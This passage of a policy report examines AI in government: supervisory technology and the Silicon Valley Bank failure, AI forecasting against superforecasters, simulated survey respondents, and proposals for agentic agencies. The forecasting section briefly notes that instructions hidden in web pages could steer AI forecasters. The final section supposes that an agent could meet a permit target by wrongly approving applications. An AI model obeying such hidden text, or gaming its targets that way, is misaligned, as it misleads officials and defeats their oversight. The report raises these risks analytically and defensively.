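Firms learn what a regulator tests for. If a rule flags anyone who cancels ten large orders in a minute, a spoofer can avoid it by cancelling nine. Neural networks have no such threshold to avoid, but they need examples to learn from. Chow called the scarcity of labelled cases one of the limits on FINRA's models, and the data scientists sometimes had to construct examples themselves. There are no known examples of a new trick until somebody notices it.

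Firms may find it easier to adapt written reports to automated oversight than to adapt their trading. Prenio describes an authority that is developing a tool to read the minutes of banks' board meetings and measure how far each director dominates the discussion. Banks that know this can write minutes in which everyone speaks. Machado similarly worries that banks will use AI to draft their reports and supervisors will use AI to read them, while the real risks stay hidden. The ECB's remedies are to sample raw data, compare a bank's account with independent figures and question anything that looks too neat.

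Outlier checks don't need examples of past failures, so they are better suited to new problems. But they only find firms that differ from the rest. If every bank makes the same mistake about house prices, none stands out. Amstad fears that much of the industry could come to rely on the same few AI models for judging risk, which would make shared mistakes more likely.

### Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank, a Californian bank that served technology companies, failed on 10 March 2023. Its assets had tripled between 2019 and 2021, and it had put much of its customers' money into long-term bonds. The bonds lost value when interest rates rose, but customers could still withdraw their deposits at any time. After the bank announced that it had sold bonds at a loss, customers withdrew more than $40 billion in a day.

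The Federal Reserve, which supervised the bank, published a review of its own work that April. It found that supervisors had not fully appreciated how vulnerable the bank was as it grew, and that when they did identify problems, they did not do enough to make the bank fix them quickly. When the bank failed, it had 31 open supervisory findings, about three times the average for similar banks. Six findings from late 2021 concerned the bank's ability to meet withdrawals.

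The bank had also breached its own limits on interest-rate risk. In April 2022 it changed its assumptions about how long customers would keep their deposits, which made the measured risk smaller without reducing the actual risk. Supervisors in several annual examinations had noticed weaknesses in how the bank managed interest-rate risk, but they issued no formal finding until November 2022. They began preparing an enforcement agreement in the summer of 2022 but hadn't delivered it when the bank failed.

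Better software could have helped with part of this. A program could have compared the bank's assumptions with its customers' behaviour, or shown senior officials every week that the bank had three times as many open findings as its peers. A tool like the ECB's Delphi, which monitors news and market indicators for each bank, might have detected the panic earlier, but officials would still have had little time to act.

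It is less clear that software would have made supervisors act sooner on what they already knew. Staff told the reviewers they had felt pressure to reduce the burden on banks and to gather more evidence before acting. AI makes evidence easier to gather, but an official reluctant to confront a bank can still ask for more. The Federal Reserve was reviewing its own supervision, and Michael Barr, who led the review, favoured stricter regulation. However, the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, also concluded that supervisors had been too slow to escalate.

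The ECB sets milestones for banks and moves to binding measures when a bank misses them. This addresses the problem more directly than a better detector would. Software could track the milestones and alert senior staff to each missed deadline. Someone would still decide whether to excuse the bank, but would have to do so openly.

### What other regulators could copy

Regulators in other industries could borrow several of these methods. They could check data when a firm submits it, compare each firm with its peers, and, before switching on a detector, estimate how many alerts their staff can investigate. They could also feed confirmed cases back into the software, as FINRA does, and agree in advance what happens when a firm ignores a finding.

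The data are harder to copy. A share trade has a time, a price and a quantity, and the buyer's and seller's brokers each keep a record, so a regulator can compare the two. Even so, regulators waited years for detailed records. The SEC ordered a single audit trail of American share and option trading in 2012, and brokers began reporting to it in 2020. Chow recalled that the early data varied so much that FINRA had to build its models on older data and then adjust them. In 2025, after a decade of European banking supervision, the ECB still found that banks were making too little progress on their risk data. Supervisors have trouble with their own data too. The World Economic Forum's *How better data practices are shaping the next phase of financial supervision* (2026) reports that 38% of financial authorities name weak data governance as a material barrier to suptech.

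The same approach is promising for scam adverts, because platforms already record who bought each advert, when and for how much, and Ofcom can demand information from them. It would be harder to use in care home inspections, because there may be no record of neglect unless a member of staff writes one.

AI companies differ from banks in the three respects that help financial supervisors. They have no common format for reporting safety tests or incidents, regulators' rights to see their internal systems are newer and narrower, and there are few past failures on which to train a detector. A regulator might also have to inspect an AI company using that company's own product. In the Cambridge Judge Business School survey, 48% of financial regulators used OpenAI's models. Even financial supervisors are not confident about overseeing AI. Fernández and colleagues report that 54% of those surveyed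 in 2025 lacked the capability to assess AI tools and models.

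## Can governments use AI forecasts to see problems earlier?

Financial supervisors mostly look for problems in figures that firms have already sent them. With a good forecast, officials could spot a problem before it appears in anyone's reports. On questions about the next few months, AI systems are now about as accurate as the best human forecasters. But American officials have had access to good human forecasts since about 2010, and British officials since 2020, with little sign that the forecasts changed their decisions.

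### Scoring a forecast

A forecaster can give a probability for a question such as "Will reported losses to scam adverts exceed £250 million in 2027?" and find out later how good the forecast was, because the question has a date and a clear test. Nobody can score a vague forecast such as "fraud may rise".

The Brier score is the usual measure of forecast accuracy on yes-or-no questions. It is the square of the difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A forecast of 70% scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if the event happens and 0.7² = 0.49 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25. A single score means little because unlikely events sometimes happen, so researchers average scores over many questions.

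In October 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* reported a score of 0.101 for the best AI model in its sample and 0.081 for superforecasters, where lower is better. A forecaster who always put 68% on the right answer would score about 0.10, and one who always put 72% on it would score about 0.08.

### How an AI forecaster works

Most AI forecasters are ordinary frontier models inside software that makes them do research first. Murphy (2026), in *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs*, describes one that works in four stages:

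1. **Retrieval.** The model searches the web, reads pages and looks up data for up to ten steps. After each step it records a probability, the evidence on each side and the questions still open, which help it choose the next search.
2. **Separate estimates.** The software runs the whole process five times. The runs can differ a lot, because different searches turn up different evidence.
3. **Aggregation.** The software combines the five answers. If they are 20%, 25%, 30%, 35% and 60%, the average is 34%.
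4. **Calibration.** The software can then correct the result using the system's past record. If events that it rated at 70% happened 78% of the time, it should raise its 70% forecasts to 78%.

The last two stages help only in some cases. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a synthesis of 11 analyses by the forecasting website Metaculus, found that calibration improved bots' average Brier score by 0.016 on yes-or-no questions. Murphy found no clear gain from calibration with the strongest model tested. Instead of averaging forecasts, some systems have another model read all the reasoning and make the final forecast. When Murphy tried this, a plain average did better.

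AI forecasts are cheap enough that a ministry could ask thousands of questions and repeat them every week. The best bots in a late 2025 contest cost their makers about $1.40 a question.

### Bots against professionals

In September 2026, AI systems took the top two places in the Metaculus Cup, a forecasting contest open to people and machines. AFP reported that no AI had won it before. A year earlier, the British company Mantic made news by coming eighth (Booth, 2025, *British AI beats human experts in contest to predict future*). But the Cup is a noisy test, since the 2025 contest had only 60 questions. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) compares such contests to exhibition matches. De Neufville, a forecaster who works with the AI company Preseen, thought in 2025 that language models couldn't compete with the best people, but he has since changed his mind.

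Metaculus also runs a stricter comparison, in which teams of ten professionals and the ten best bots answer the same questions and the bots can't see the professionals' answers. The score depends on how much probability each team gave to what happened. On a yes-or-no question, a team that gave the actual outcome 41% when the other team gave it 50% loses about 20 points. In the second quarter of 2025, the bots were 20 points behind on average. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that by summer 2026 they were 0.26 points behind, which is a statistical tie. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot. Choosing the right bots also mattered, because a team of all 274 was about 12 points behind the professionals.

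In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported a similar result from the institute's own test, which could not distinguish the performance of several AI systems from that of superforecasters. However, the institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024 and has had to extrapolate from them since. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects to comparing current AI systems with people who last made forecasts for the test two years ago. Good Judgment has a commercial interest in this argument because it sells human forecasts, but the institute also concedes that the extrapolation gets less reliable with time, and it planned a new human round for autumn 2026.

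Half of ForecastBench's questions come from prediction markets and similar websites, and the leading systems see the current market price before they answer. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) checked whether they improve on that price. None of the 527 forecasters on the leaderboard in August, including simple baselines and people, beat it by more than luck could explain. When an event has a busy market, a ministry can therefore use the market price as its forecast.

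AI could add more where there is no market. Murphy's system clearly beat simple historical averages on questions about data series, such as whether a statistic would be higher in 30 days. But it scored only 62.7, against 58.3 for the averages, on an index where guessing scores 50 and perfect forecasts score 100.

### What the contests leave out

Most questions in these contests are about the near future. In Metaculus's spring 2026 contest, bots had to forecast how many cars Tesla would deliver in the first quarter, and whether OpenAI would file to sell shares by 15 March. Governments often need to look further ahead. Britain's rules on scam adverts will have taken about five years to write, so an official would have needed a forecast for 2027 in 2022.

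Alexander (2026), in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, asked a commercial AI forecaster for the chance that Americans would catch half as many colds by 2040. It used 212 sources and estimated 7%, which took five minutes and cost $8. A second AI's estimate was 8.8%, and a human superforecaster's was 5–10%. The agreement is reassuring, but all three could have relied on the same evidence and made the same mistake, and nobody can score the forecasts until 2040.

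Forecasters have already made one large mistake about AI itself. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 superforecasters and subject experts to forecast long-term risks. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scored them on 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025, and the two groups did equally well overall. But the superforecasters had given AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the experts had given it 8.6%. AI systems from two companies reached that standard in July 2025.

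Contests can also reward habits that would be dangerous in a period of rapid change. Metaculus's standard prompt tells its bots to favour the status quo because "the world changes slowly most of the time". This is good advice for a question about the next three months, but not for the situation that worries MacAskill and Moorhouse, in which a century of technical progress happens in a decade.

Officials can partly get around the long wait by asking about early signs. In 2022, for example, they could have asked whether a convincing fake video of a celebrity could be made for less than £10 within a year. The answer would have come in time to be useful, and a record of such answers would have shown whose forecasts to trust. Somebody still has to know which signs to ask about.

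### Good forecasts that officials ignored

IARPA, the agency that funds research for American intelligence, ran a forecasting tournament from 2011 to 2015. University teams recruited volunteers to answer about 500 questions on world events. The Good Judgment Project, led by the psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers, won so clearly that IARPA dropped the other teams after two years. The project averaged many people's estimates, gave more weight to people with good records, and moved the result further from 50%. AI forecasters now combine estimates in much the same way. The project called its best 2% of volunteers superforecasters, and the company Good Judgment grew out of the project.

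From 2010 to 2020, the intelligence agencies also ran a secret prediction market in which their staff bet on events. In 2018, Bradley Stastny and Paul Lehner compared its forecasts with those in the agencies' written reports and found the market more accurate. The psychologist David Mandel replied that it was too soon to tell, partly because readers had to guess what probability each report's wording implied. Laura Resnick Samotin, Jeffrey Friedman and Michael Horowitz, who studied the market's history, blamed its closure on bureaucratic obstacles more than on doubts about its accuracy.

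Britain started a similar platform, Cosmic Bazaar, in April 2020. Within a year, about 1,300 people from 41 departments and several allied countries had made more than 10,000 forecasts. These figures show that officials enjoyed forecasting, but not that it changed any minister's decision.

After the SARS outbreak of 2003, Singapore set up a horizon-scanning programme, which searches widely for early signs of change, usually without attaching probabilities. It also writes national scenarios every few years, which ministries use in their own planning. Foresight therefore has a regular place in Singapore's government, which the American market never had. But nobody can say how accurate the work is, because a scenario without a probability can't be scored.

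The American and British platforms had several problems that better accuracy wouldn't solve. Their organisers chose questions that would have clear answers, which often weren't the ones ministers had to decide. De Neufville also points out that a probability on its own is of little use to decision makers, who need to know why something is likely and what would make it more or less so. A minister can get that explanation from an analyst but not from a market. Analysts may also not welcome a rival source that shows how often they are wrong.

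AI helps most by supplying the missing explanation. For a few dollars, it can give its reasons, answer follow-up questions and compare alternatives. Bright Line Watch is a group of political scientists who monitor American democracy. Its *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026) shows forecasts from three AI companies, with their reasoning, next to forecasts by experts and the public. A ministry could copy this format for its own questions. The written reasoning may not be what produced the forecast, though, so the track record is still the better reason to trust it.

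### When a probability should lead to action

Suppose that preparing hospitals for a severe flu season costs £10 million and would avert a £100 million loss if the season turns out to be severe. If the probability of a severe season is 10%, preparing saves £10 million on average, which equals its cost, so the government should prepare when the probability is above 10%. In general, the threshold is the cost of preparing divided by the loss it would avert. If preparing would avert only £50 million, the threshold rises to 20%.

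The rule is hard to apply when a forecast uses vague language. Official guidance for American intelligence analysts defines "very unlikely" as 5–20%. A minister who reads that a severe season is "very unlikely" can't tell whether to prepare, because the rule's threshold is inside that range.

This is also why officials who follow good forecasts can look foolish. When the chance of a severe season is 15%, they should prepare, yet 17 times out of 20 the severe season won't come and the £10 million spent on preparation will look like waste. An auditor would have to judge the whole series of decisions, since one case can't show whether the policy was right.

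A good Brier score doesn't guarantee good decisions either. Suppose the true probability is 15%, one forecaster says 8% and another says 22%. Both are off by seven percentage points, so they get the same score on average. But a government that relies on the first won't prepare, and loses an average of £5 million each time.

Very rare disasters are even harder to forecast. Many successful bots never give extreme probabilities, because one confident mistake can wipe out a season's gains. Murphy's system doesn't go below 2%. If preparing for a disaster costs £10 million and would avert a loss of £1 billion, preparing is worthwhile when the probability is above 1%. A system with a 2% floor would put every such disaster above that threshold, however unlikely it was. Governments that want help with rare events need systems built and tested for that purpose, and the testing takes a very large number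 of questions.

### Forecasts about the government's own choices

Ministers usually want a conditional forecast, which gives the probability of an outcome if the government takes a particular action. They can then compare the forecast for each option. The trouble is that a government's decision to act is itself evidence about the problem. Suppose fraud is equally likely to grow quickly or slowly next year, and a new rule would cut losses by a fifth either way:

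| | Losses with the rule | Losses without it | Chance that the government adopts it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud grows quickly | £240 million | £300 million | 80% |
| Fraud grows slowly | £80 million | £100 million | 20% |

A well-calibrated forecaster would expect fraud losses of £208 million if the government adopts the rule and £140 million if it doesn't. The rule appears to make fraud worse because governments mostly adopt it when fraud is already growing quickly. An official needs to know what would happen if the government adopted the rule for reasons unrelated to fraud, such as a lottery. A model can estimate this, but the estimate is hard to check because the government sees only the result of the choice it makes.

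Forecasts can also change what they predict. If a system gives a 60% chance of a hospital bed shortage and the health service responds by hiring staff, the shortage may not happen. The system would then get a Brier score of 0.36, while one that gave a 10% chance would get 0.01 (lower is better), even though the first system was the useful one. A forecast can also make an event more likely. If a regulator had published a forecast in early 2023 that Silicon Valley Bank would probably fail, customers might have withdrawn their money even sooner. Keeping such forecasts secret avoids this, but then outsiders can't check them.

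Anyone who gains from a decision has a reason to influence the forecast behind it. In the flu example, moving the probability from 12% to 8% is enough to cancel the £10 million programme. Since many AI forecasters use market prices, a company could shift their answers by placing bets in a market with few traders. It could also publish misleading articles or hide instructions in a web page for the software to find. Officials can influence forecasts too, by trying several wordings of a question and reporting the one whose answer suits them. Alexander's human superforecaster gave a range of 5–10% partly because the question about colds was ambiguously worded. A department can make manipulation harder by recording every question it asks, including the ones it doesn't use, and by checking important answers against a system that doesn't see market prices.

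### Forecasts and scenarios on demand

Forethought calls its proposed forecasting tool "ambient superforecasting" because people would use it as casually as a search engine. Someone might ask how good British AI will be in two years. The tool would turn this into several precise questions, look up how often similar things have happened, search for news and return probabilities with an explanation. It would also explain how its precise questions differ from what the user meant, and flag subjects on which its record is weak. This would help with questions that no forecasting contest covers, including most of a ministry's. Forethought thinks a basic version is already feasible, but warns that models often fail to detect when a question is unlike any they have encountered.

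Its second tool, "scenario planning on tap", would explore what might happen rather than estimate what will. A user would describe a situation and a proposed action, such as a ban on AI-made adverts. The software would identify the main people and organisations involved, and a model would simulate what each of them does. Another model, acting as game master, would determine the consequences. After hundreds of runs, the software would report which outcomes were common and which early events made the most difference. Some researchers test policies in a similar way on simulated populations, but this tool would follow a few important actors instead of thousands of ordinary people.

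Scenario planning normally takes workshops and a lot of expert time, so a version that needs less of both could help officials consider possibilities they would otherwise miss. But a bias in the game master would affect every run, so repeating the simulation wouldn't reveal it. Even if 300 of 500 runs end in a trade dispute, the real chance of one may not be 60%. Forethought suggests testing the software on past events, using models with no information about what came later. Keeping later information out is difficult even for simple forecasts. Murphy used four separate filters, and about 1.5% of the search results still contained some.

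Foresight practitioners have similar doubts. In a World Economic Forum and OECD survey of 167 of them from 55 countries, respondents valued AI mainly for saving time on repetitive tasks. Many didn't trust the quality of what it wrote, because it invents things and draws on existing knowledge when their job is to imagine something new. This criticism applies more to scenarios than to forecasts, which people can score against what happens.

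Forethought expects governments and companies to be the main users of AI forecasting tools at first, because the best ones may need a lot of computing power. It worries that the richest organisations could use better foresight to outmanoeuvre everyone else, and that people could use the tools to plan illegal schemes. It also thinks a tool that is good for an organisation won't spread unless someone inside has a reason to risk their reputation on it. A forecasting unit in a finance ministry might find such a person in the official who sets the emergency reserve, who already has to guess how likely each emergency is.

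## Can policies be tested on simulated people?

A ministry planning a new benefit needs to know who would gain, who would lose and what it would cost. Governments already estimate this by applying the proposed rules to data on real households, but that method mostly leaves out how people would respond to the rules. Some researchers hope to fill this gap with language models that imitate individuals. In tests, these models predict people's answers to familiar survey questions fairly well, but they are much worse at predicting reactions to something new, which is what a ministry most needs to know.

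### Adding up real households

The University of Essex and the European Commission jointly develop EUROMOD, a microsimulation model of taxes and benefits across the European Union. An analyst enters the new rules, and the model calculates what each household in a sample would pay and receive, then adds up the results. The Commission describes the sample as representative of households in each member state. Each household has a weight, the number of similar households it stands for. If a household with a weight of 1,500 gains €20 a week, for example, it adds €30,000 a week to the cost of the policy.

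Leventi, Papini and Tumino (2022) used the model and techniques for updating older data to estimate the pandemic's effect on incomes in 2020. Incomes before taxes and benefits fell sharply in most member states, and poorer households suffered most. Taxes and benefits absorbed a significant part of the loss.

EUROMOD assumes that nobody changes their behaviour, so people work the same hours after a tax rise as before it. The make-up of the population also stays fixed, according to *EUROMOD*, the model's main academic description. When the project began, researchers considered adding people's responses. *Modeling Behavioural Response in EUROMOD* suggests that this might be practical for consumer spending, because shoppers adjust quickly.

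A simpler problem with benefits is that many eligible people never claim them. Almeida, De Poli and Hernández Martín (2022) explain that microsimulation tends to overestimate minimum-income benefits, mainly because analysts lack data on take-up (the share of eligible people who claim) and on eligibility conditions other than income. The European Commission now offers extensions that adjust for take-up, but analysts still have to know or guess the rate.

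Suppose 500,000 people are eligible for a payment of £1,000. If everyone claims, it costs £500 million. The ministry predicts that 80% will claim and budgets £400 million, but only 60% do. It spends £100 million less than it budgeted, and 100,000 people it expected to help get nothing. If it had predicted 60% and 80% had claimed, it would have had to find an extra £100 million during the year. Each percentage point of error in the predicted claim rate makes the budget wrong by £5 million, even if the software applies the rules correctly.

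### Building a simulated person

The simplest simulated person is a language model told to answer as, say, a 45-year-old nurse in Ohio who votes Democrat. In 2023, Argyle and colleagues gave models the demographic details of real survey respondents and called the results "silicon samples". A digital twin of an individual needs more information, such as the person's answers to earlier surveys or an interview transcript. Researchers then ask the model and the real person the same new questions and compare the answers.

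Researchers can also let simulated people interact. The 25 characters in *Generative Agents* (2023) lived in a virtual town called Smallville, where they remembered events, made plans and talked to one another. After two simulated days, the researchers asked each character about a Valentine's Day party and an election for mayor, to see how far the news had spread. Over those two days, the share of pairs of characters who knew each other rose from about 17% to 74%.

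A larger experiment at the Stanford Graduate School of Business gave 20,000 agents profiles from census data and placed them on a network copied from real Twitter users. The agents then used a simulated social network for 30 rounds, with each round representing a day in the run-up to an election. Mohsen Bayati of Stanford points out that nobody could run such an experiment in the real world. That is a good reason to simulate it, but it also leaves no real result to compare with the simulated one.

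### A thousand interviews

The best-known comparison of simulated people with real ones is *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024). An AI voice interviewer talked to 1,052 American adults for about two hours each about their lives and opinions. Participants then completed surveys, economic games and experiments. They repeated the surveys and games two weeks later, because people don't always give the same answer twice.

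The original version of the paper reported that the simulations matched people's answers on the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey, 85% as accurately as the people matched their own earlier answers. The revised version uses a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5, and shows how much each kind of information helped:

| Source of the answers | Share matching the person's own |
|---|---|
| Always choosing the sample's most common answer | 59.3% |
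| Model given demographics only | 60.4% |
| Model given other survey answers | 69.3% |
| Model given the interview | 69.4% |
| Model given both | 72.8% |
| The same person two weeks later | 79.5% |

Dividing 72.8 by 79.5 gives about 92%, the equivalent of the earlier 85%. But always choosing the most common answer would score about 75% on the same measure without any AI, so a high score is less impressive than it seems. Demographics alone added almost nothing, while the interviews added a lot, partly because they contained the answers to about one question in ten and gave a basis for inferring the answers to about four more in ten. For example, if someone is a full-time student, they probably don't have a supervisor at work.

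The extra information didn't help with the economic games, in which participants made choices with real money at stake. The model's average error was 0.29 on a scale from 0 to 1, slightly worse than predicting the average choice for everyone, and its choices were closer to the highest-earning ones than people's were. This suggests that simulated people may be poor predictors of benefit take-up. Real people miss out on benefits because they haven't heard of them or find the form too daunting, whereas a simulated person who always notices the most profitable option would probably claim.

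### Twins on new questions

Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) describe a harder test in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*. They built digital twins of Americans who had answered more than 500 questions, then ran 19 new studies with 1,784 of those people. The studies measured 164 outcomes on subjects such as hiring algorithms, privacy and misinformation.

One measure was how close each twin's answer came to the person's. On a scale from 1 to 7, a twin that answers 6 when the person answers 5 is off by a sixth of the range, so it scores 0.83. The twins averaged 0.748, compared with 0.734 for a model given no information about the person and 0.629 for random answers. Giving each twin more than 500 of the person's answers had therefore improved accuracy very little.

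Another measure was whether the twins differed from one another in the same way as the people did. A correlation of 1 would be a perfect match, and 0 would mean no relation. The average was 0.20, which Peng and colleagues liken to the link between height and intelligence. Twins that had only demographic information averaged about 0.15. Twins can improve on one measure and not the other. For example, if two people rate their lack of control at 2 and 4, twins that answer 3 and 3 are each one point off, and so are twins that answer 3 and 5, but only the second pair shows which person feels it more.

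The twins also got averages wrong, which may be all a ministry cares about. Their average answer typically differed from the human average by 0.35 standard deviations, about the error expected from surveying ten people. Using ten thousand twins wouldn't fix this, because they would share the same bias.

The twins' answers also varied less than those of the people they imitated on 154 of the 164 outcomes. The twins were more accurate for people with more education and higher incomes, who are the least likely to need a new benefit. Their answers also showed more willingness to pay taxes for everyone's healthcare than the people's own answers did, so a minister who relied on them might overestimate support for a tax rise.

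Park and colleagues found smaller gaps. With both interview and survey data, accuracy differed by 2.7 points between education groups, no more than people's consistency in their own answers did. A newer model may explain some of this, but Peng and colleagues also tried GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, and neither beat the older GPT-4.1 overall. The questions may matter more, because the General Social Survey asks about religion, family and politics, which the interviews also covered, whereas many of Peng and colleagues' questions were unlike anything in the twins' data.

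Later tests mostly agree with Peng and colleagues. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) tested whether models could predict people's personality scores from their writing. Many models stayed close to typical scores, which produces a low average error but fails for anyone unusual. GPT-4 did best, though only on some traits.

The Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, compared surveys of AI-simulated respondents with its own surveys. Smith (2026) concludes in *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* that the simulated surveys estimate public opinion poorly, with especially large errors for Republicans and Black adults. Smith (2026) also reports in *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* that the simulated respondents exaggerated the differences between demographic groups and made some opinions look nearly universal. These errors could mislead an official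 who wants to know which groups will object to a policy.

Verasight sells surveys of real people, so it has an interest in synthetic ones failing, but its test of them gave a clear result. In Verasight's *Did Synthetic "Polls" Beat Real Surveys in the 2026 Senate Elections?*, the typical error on the margin between the two parties in 14 races was 8.3 points for synthetic polls and 6.4 for averages of real polls. The synthetic polls were still of some use, although even the real polls weren't very precise. But Verasight's *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?* describes the company's attempt to build the best synthetic poll it could, and reports success only on the overall pattern of partisan opinion on a few prominent political questions.

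### From opinions to effects

Researchers have simulated people's reactions to a universal basic income, to campaigns against vaccine hesitancy and, in *Conditional Endorsement* (2026), to Canada's national AI strategy. A government usually wants to know the difference between what people do with its policy and what they would do without it. A simulation can describe the population well and still get that difference wrong.

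Suppose 60% of eligible people claim the £1,000 payment, and a reminder letter would raise this to 62%. A simulation might correctly predict 60% without the letter but predict 70% with it. This would overstate the letter's effect fivefold and add an unnecessary £40 million to the budget, and the error would not be visible until the letter was sent.

*Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects* (2026) tests this problem directly. The researchers simulated messages and other interventions on climate change that earlier randomised experiments had tried in many countries, so the true effects were known. Some simulations passed the usual realism checks but still misjudged the effects. Park and colleagues found a similar problem when they simulated five published experiments. Simulations given only demographic information made the typical effect 8.2 times too large,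 and those given interviews and surveys made it 4.9 times too large.

Simulated answers can depend on the wording of the instructions as well as on the data. *Simulating Tenant Responses to Energy Policy Interventions with Transaction-Cost-Aware LLM Agent* (2026) cites a 2024 study by Bisbee and colleagues in which simulated answers matched broad averages but changed when the researchers reworded the instructions. An official who rephrased the instructions could therefore get a different estimate of how many people would take up a policy.

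### Searching for a better tax

Some researchers use simulated people to look for new policies as well as to test existing ones. In the AI Economist, a series of studies that began at the software company Salesforce, simulated workers and a simulated tax planner learned by trial and error, and the planner's taxes did better than fixed tax schedules. *LLM Economist* (Karten, Li and colleagues, 2025) instead uses a language model for both the workers and the planner, and the model can also generate reasons for its choices.

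Their simulation has 100 workers, each with a short biography and an earning power drawn from US census data. One is a 32-year-old entrepreneur who sees higher taxes as a punishment for success. Workers choose how many hours to work, and the government taxes their income and shares the revenue equally among them. After 128 rounds, once the workers have adapted, the planner can change each of the seven federal tax rates by up to 20 percentage points. Its instructions include the best tax schedule so far, which it tries to beat.

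The planner's goal is to maximize total welfare. Each worker has a utility score that rises with after-tax income and falls with hours worked, and the simulation divides this score by the worker's pre-tax income. The same gain in utility therefore counts ten times as much for someone who earns $20,000 as for someone who earns $200,000.

The planner's best schedule produced 93% more welfare than the actual US rates. An ordinary search that started from that schedule and tried variations raised the gain to 114%. In another setting, with three tax brackets, a standard formula from economics also beat the planner.

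These gains depend on what the researchers assumed. In the version with seven brackets, workers who dislike their taxes lose utility, and being one bracket out halves their utility. A planner can therefore score well by setting rates that suit the workers' biographies. Those biographies match the census on each trait separately but not on how traits combine, and the workers' earning power never changes. When the researchers removed a sentence from the planner's instructions telling it to stick with a good schedule once it had found one, welfare fell from 85% of the best achievable to 63%. Unlike EUROMOD, the LLM Economist simulates how people react to a policy, but its workers are invented rather than real households. A finance ministry could use the LLM Economist to generate ideas, but it couldn't treat the 93% as an estimate for the United States.

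Karten and colleagues also let the workers elect the planner. In a group of three, two workers kept electing each other and the third ended up about 25% worse off. The researchers hadn't programmed this behavior, but the model's training data almost certainly included a lot of writing about majority rule.

### Trials in government

*Before It Goes Public* describes Echo, a modest tool built by GovTech Singapore, the government's technology agency. An official pastes in a draft announcement, and several AI personas respond to it. The team built the personas from transcripts of real focus groups so that their objections would come from things Singaporeans have said. It tried Echo on a sample Budget announcement about a S$2 billion scheme to help employers raise low wages. A small-business owner persona complained about costs and regulation, and a critical intellectual persona asked what would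 happen when the money ran out after three years. Better wording might answer the business owner's complaint, but the question about funding concerns the policy itself.

GovTech says the personas produce "hypotheses, not conclusions", and it wants officials to use them to prepare for focus groups, not as a replacement for those groups. The example tested a message and did not estimate how many employers would join the scheme.

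Other researchers want to simulate whole societies. In *new paper on limits of agency at aamas 2025*, Chopra, Kumar and colleagues present their AgentTorch simulator as a way to create digital twins that can inform policy on anything from public health to economic planning. They also list a publication on its use in New Zealand. It isn't clear whether any government has yet based a decision on a digital twin of a society.

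Officials using a simulation may care less about whether it is realistic in general than about whether it justifies a specific change. *What Makes LLM Agent Simulations Useful for Policy Practice?* (2025) describes an emergency preparedness project with policymakers at one institution, who wanted to know whether a simulation could support a change in training, staffing, messages or buildings. They found it most useful when they could check the simulated behaviour against what they already knew. When the behaviour looked wrong, they explained what people would really do, which put unwritten knowledge into words.

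### Screening and pilots

The case for simulated people is strongest when they help officials decide what to test on real ones. GovTech says that organising focus groups and revising a message can take months, so an agency can test only a few versions. If a benefits office has 20 drafts of a reminder letter and enough money to try three, it needs to rank the drafts, not predict the exact effect of each. Park and colleagues' results give some support for using simulations this way. Their simulations exaggerated the effects of experiments, but the simulated and real effects had a correlation of 0.92, so effects that were larger in the simulation were mostly larger in reality.

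But that figure comes from only five experiments. In one, the real participants showed no clear effect, while simulations given demographic information showed a positive effect and those given survey answers showed a negative one. Screening can also miss a good letter, because nobody will test one that the simulation wrongly ranked last. An office can limit this risk by adding a few randomly chosen drafts to the trial, which would also show whether the ranking was accurate.

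A deeper objection is that a language model learns from records of what people have already done and said. Peng and colleagues tested the default effect, people's tendency to stay with an option preselected for them. The twins showed it strongly in a famous experiment but not in a new one, probably because the model's training data included descriptions of the famous one. Simulations may therefore be most accurate for experiments whose results are already known. A policy without precedent, such as a payment to people whose jobs AI has replaced, has no past result to check the simulation against.

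Microsimulation has the same weakness in predicting behaviour, but its arithmetic still works for a rule that nobody has tried. A ministry can calculate who would be eligible, then set out the cost at several rates of take-up rather than one. In the example above, the cost would range from £300 million at 60% take-up to £400 million at 80%. Simulating people could suggest why take-up might be low, but a pilot would measure it. If 5,000 eligible people took part and 60% claimed, the sampling error would be about 1.4 percentage points either way, or £7 million on the national budget, provided that the participants resembled eligible people across the country. Simulating people can shorten the list of versions worth piloting, but officials still have to wait for real people to claim in the pilot.

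## Could AI agents staff a government agency?

Officials who use forecasts and simulations still open the files, write the letters and sign the decisions themselves. Some proposals would give much of that work to AI agents. In *Governing with agentic AI* (2026), an international OECD working group of officials argues that agents could be valuable, but that the technology is developing faster than the safeguards it needs.

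### Agencies that work to targets

The fullest proposal is *The Agentic State* (Ilves, Kilian and colleagues, 2025), a white paper whose lead author, Luukas Ilves, used to be Estonia's chief information officer. It compares the arrival of AI agents to the invention of modern bureaucracy in the 19th century. The May 2025 edition covers ten layers of government, from public services to procurement, and the October edition covers twelve, according to ComplexDiscovery's article, also titled *The Agentic State*.

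Ilves and colleagues would give agents an outcome to reach and let them work out the steps, whereas officials normally follow a procedure. One agent might have to approve 90% of construction permits within ten days while enforcing zoning and climate standards. Another might have to decide routine benefit claims with over 97% accuracy and explain each decision in plain language. Civil servants would choose the targets, oversee the most important decisions and deal with unusual cases.

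The wording of the targets matters a lot. The permit target, read literally, counts approvals, so an agent could meet it by approving applications that it should refuse. The condition about enforcing standards is meant to prevent this, but checking it requires somebody to re-examine permits, whereas a computer can count the days each one took. The benefits target of 97% accuracy would allow 30,000 wrong decisions a year at a ministry that handles a million claims. Officials may make more mistakes than that, but the ministry won't know unless it measures their error rate before it replaces them.

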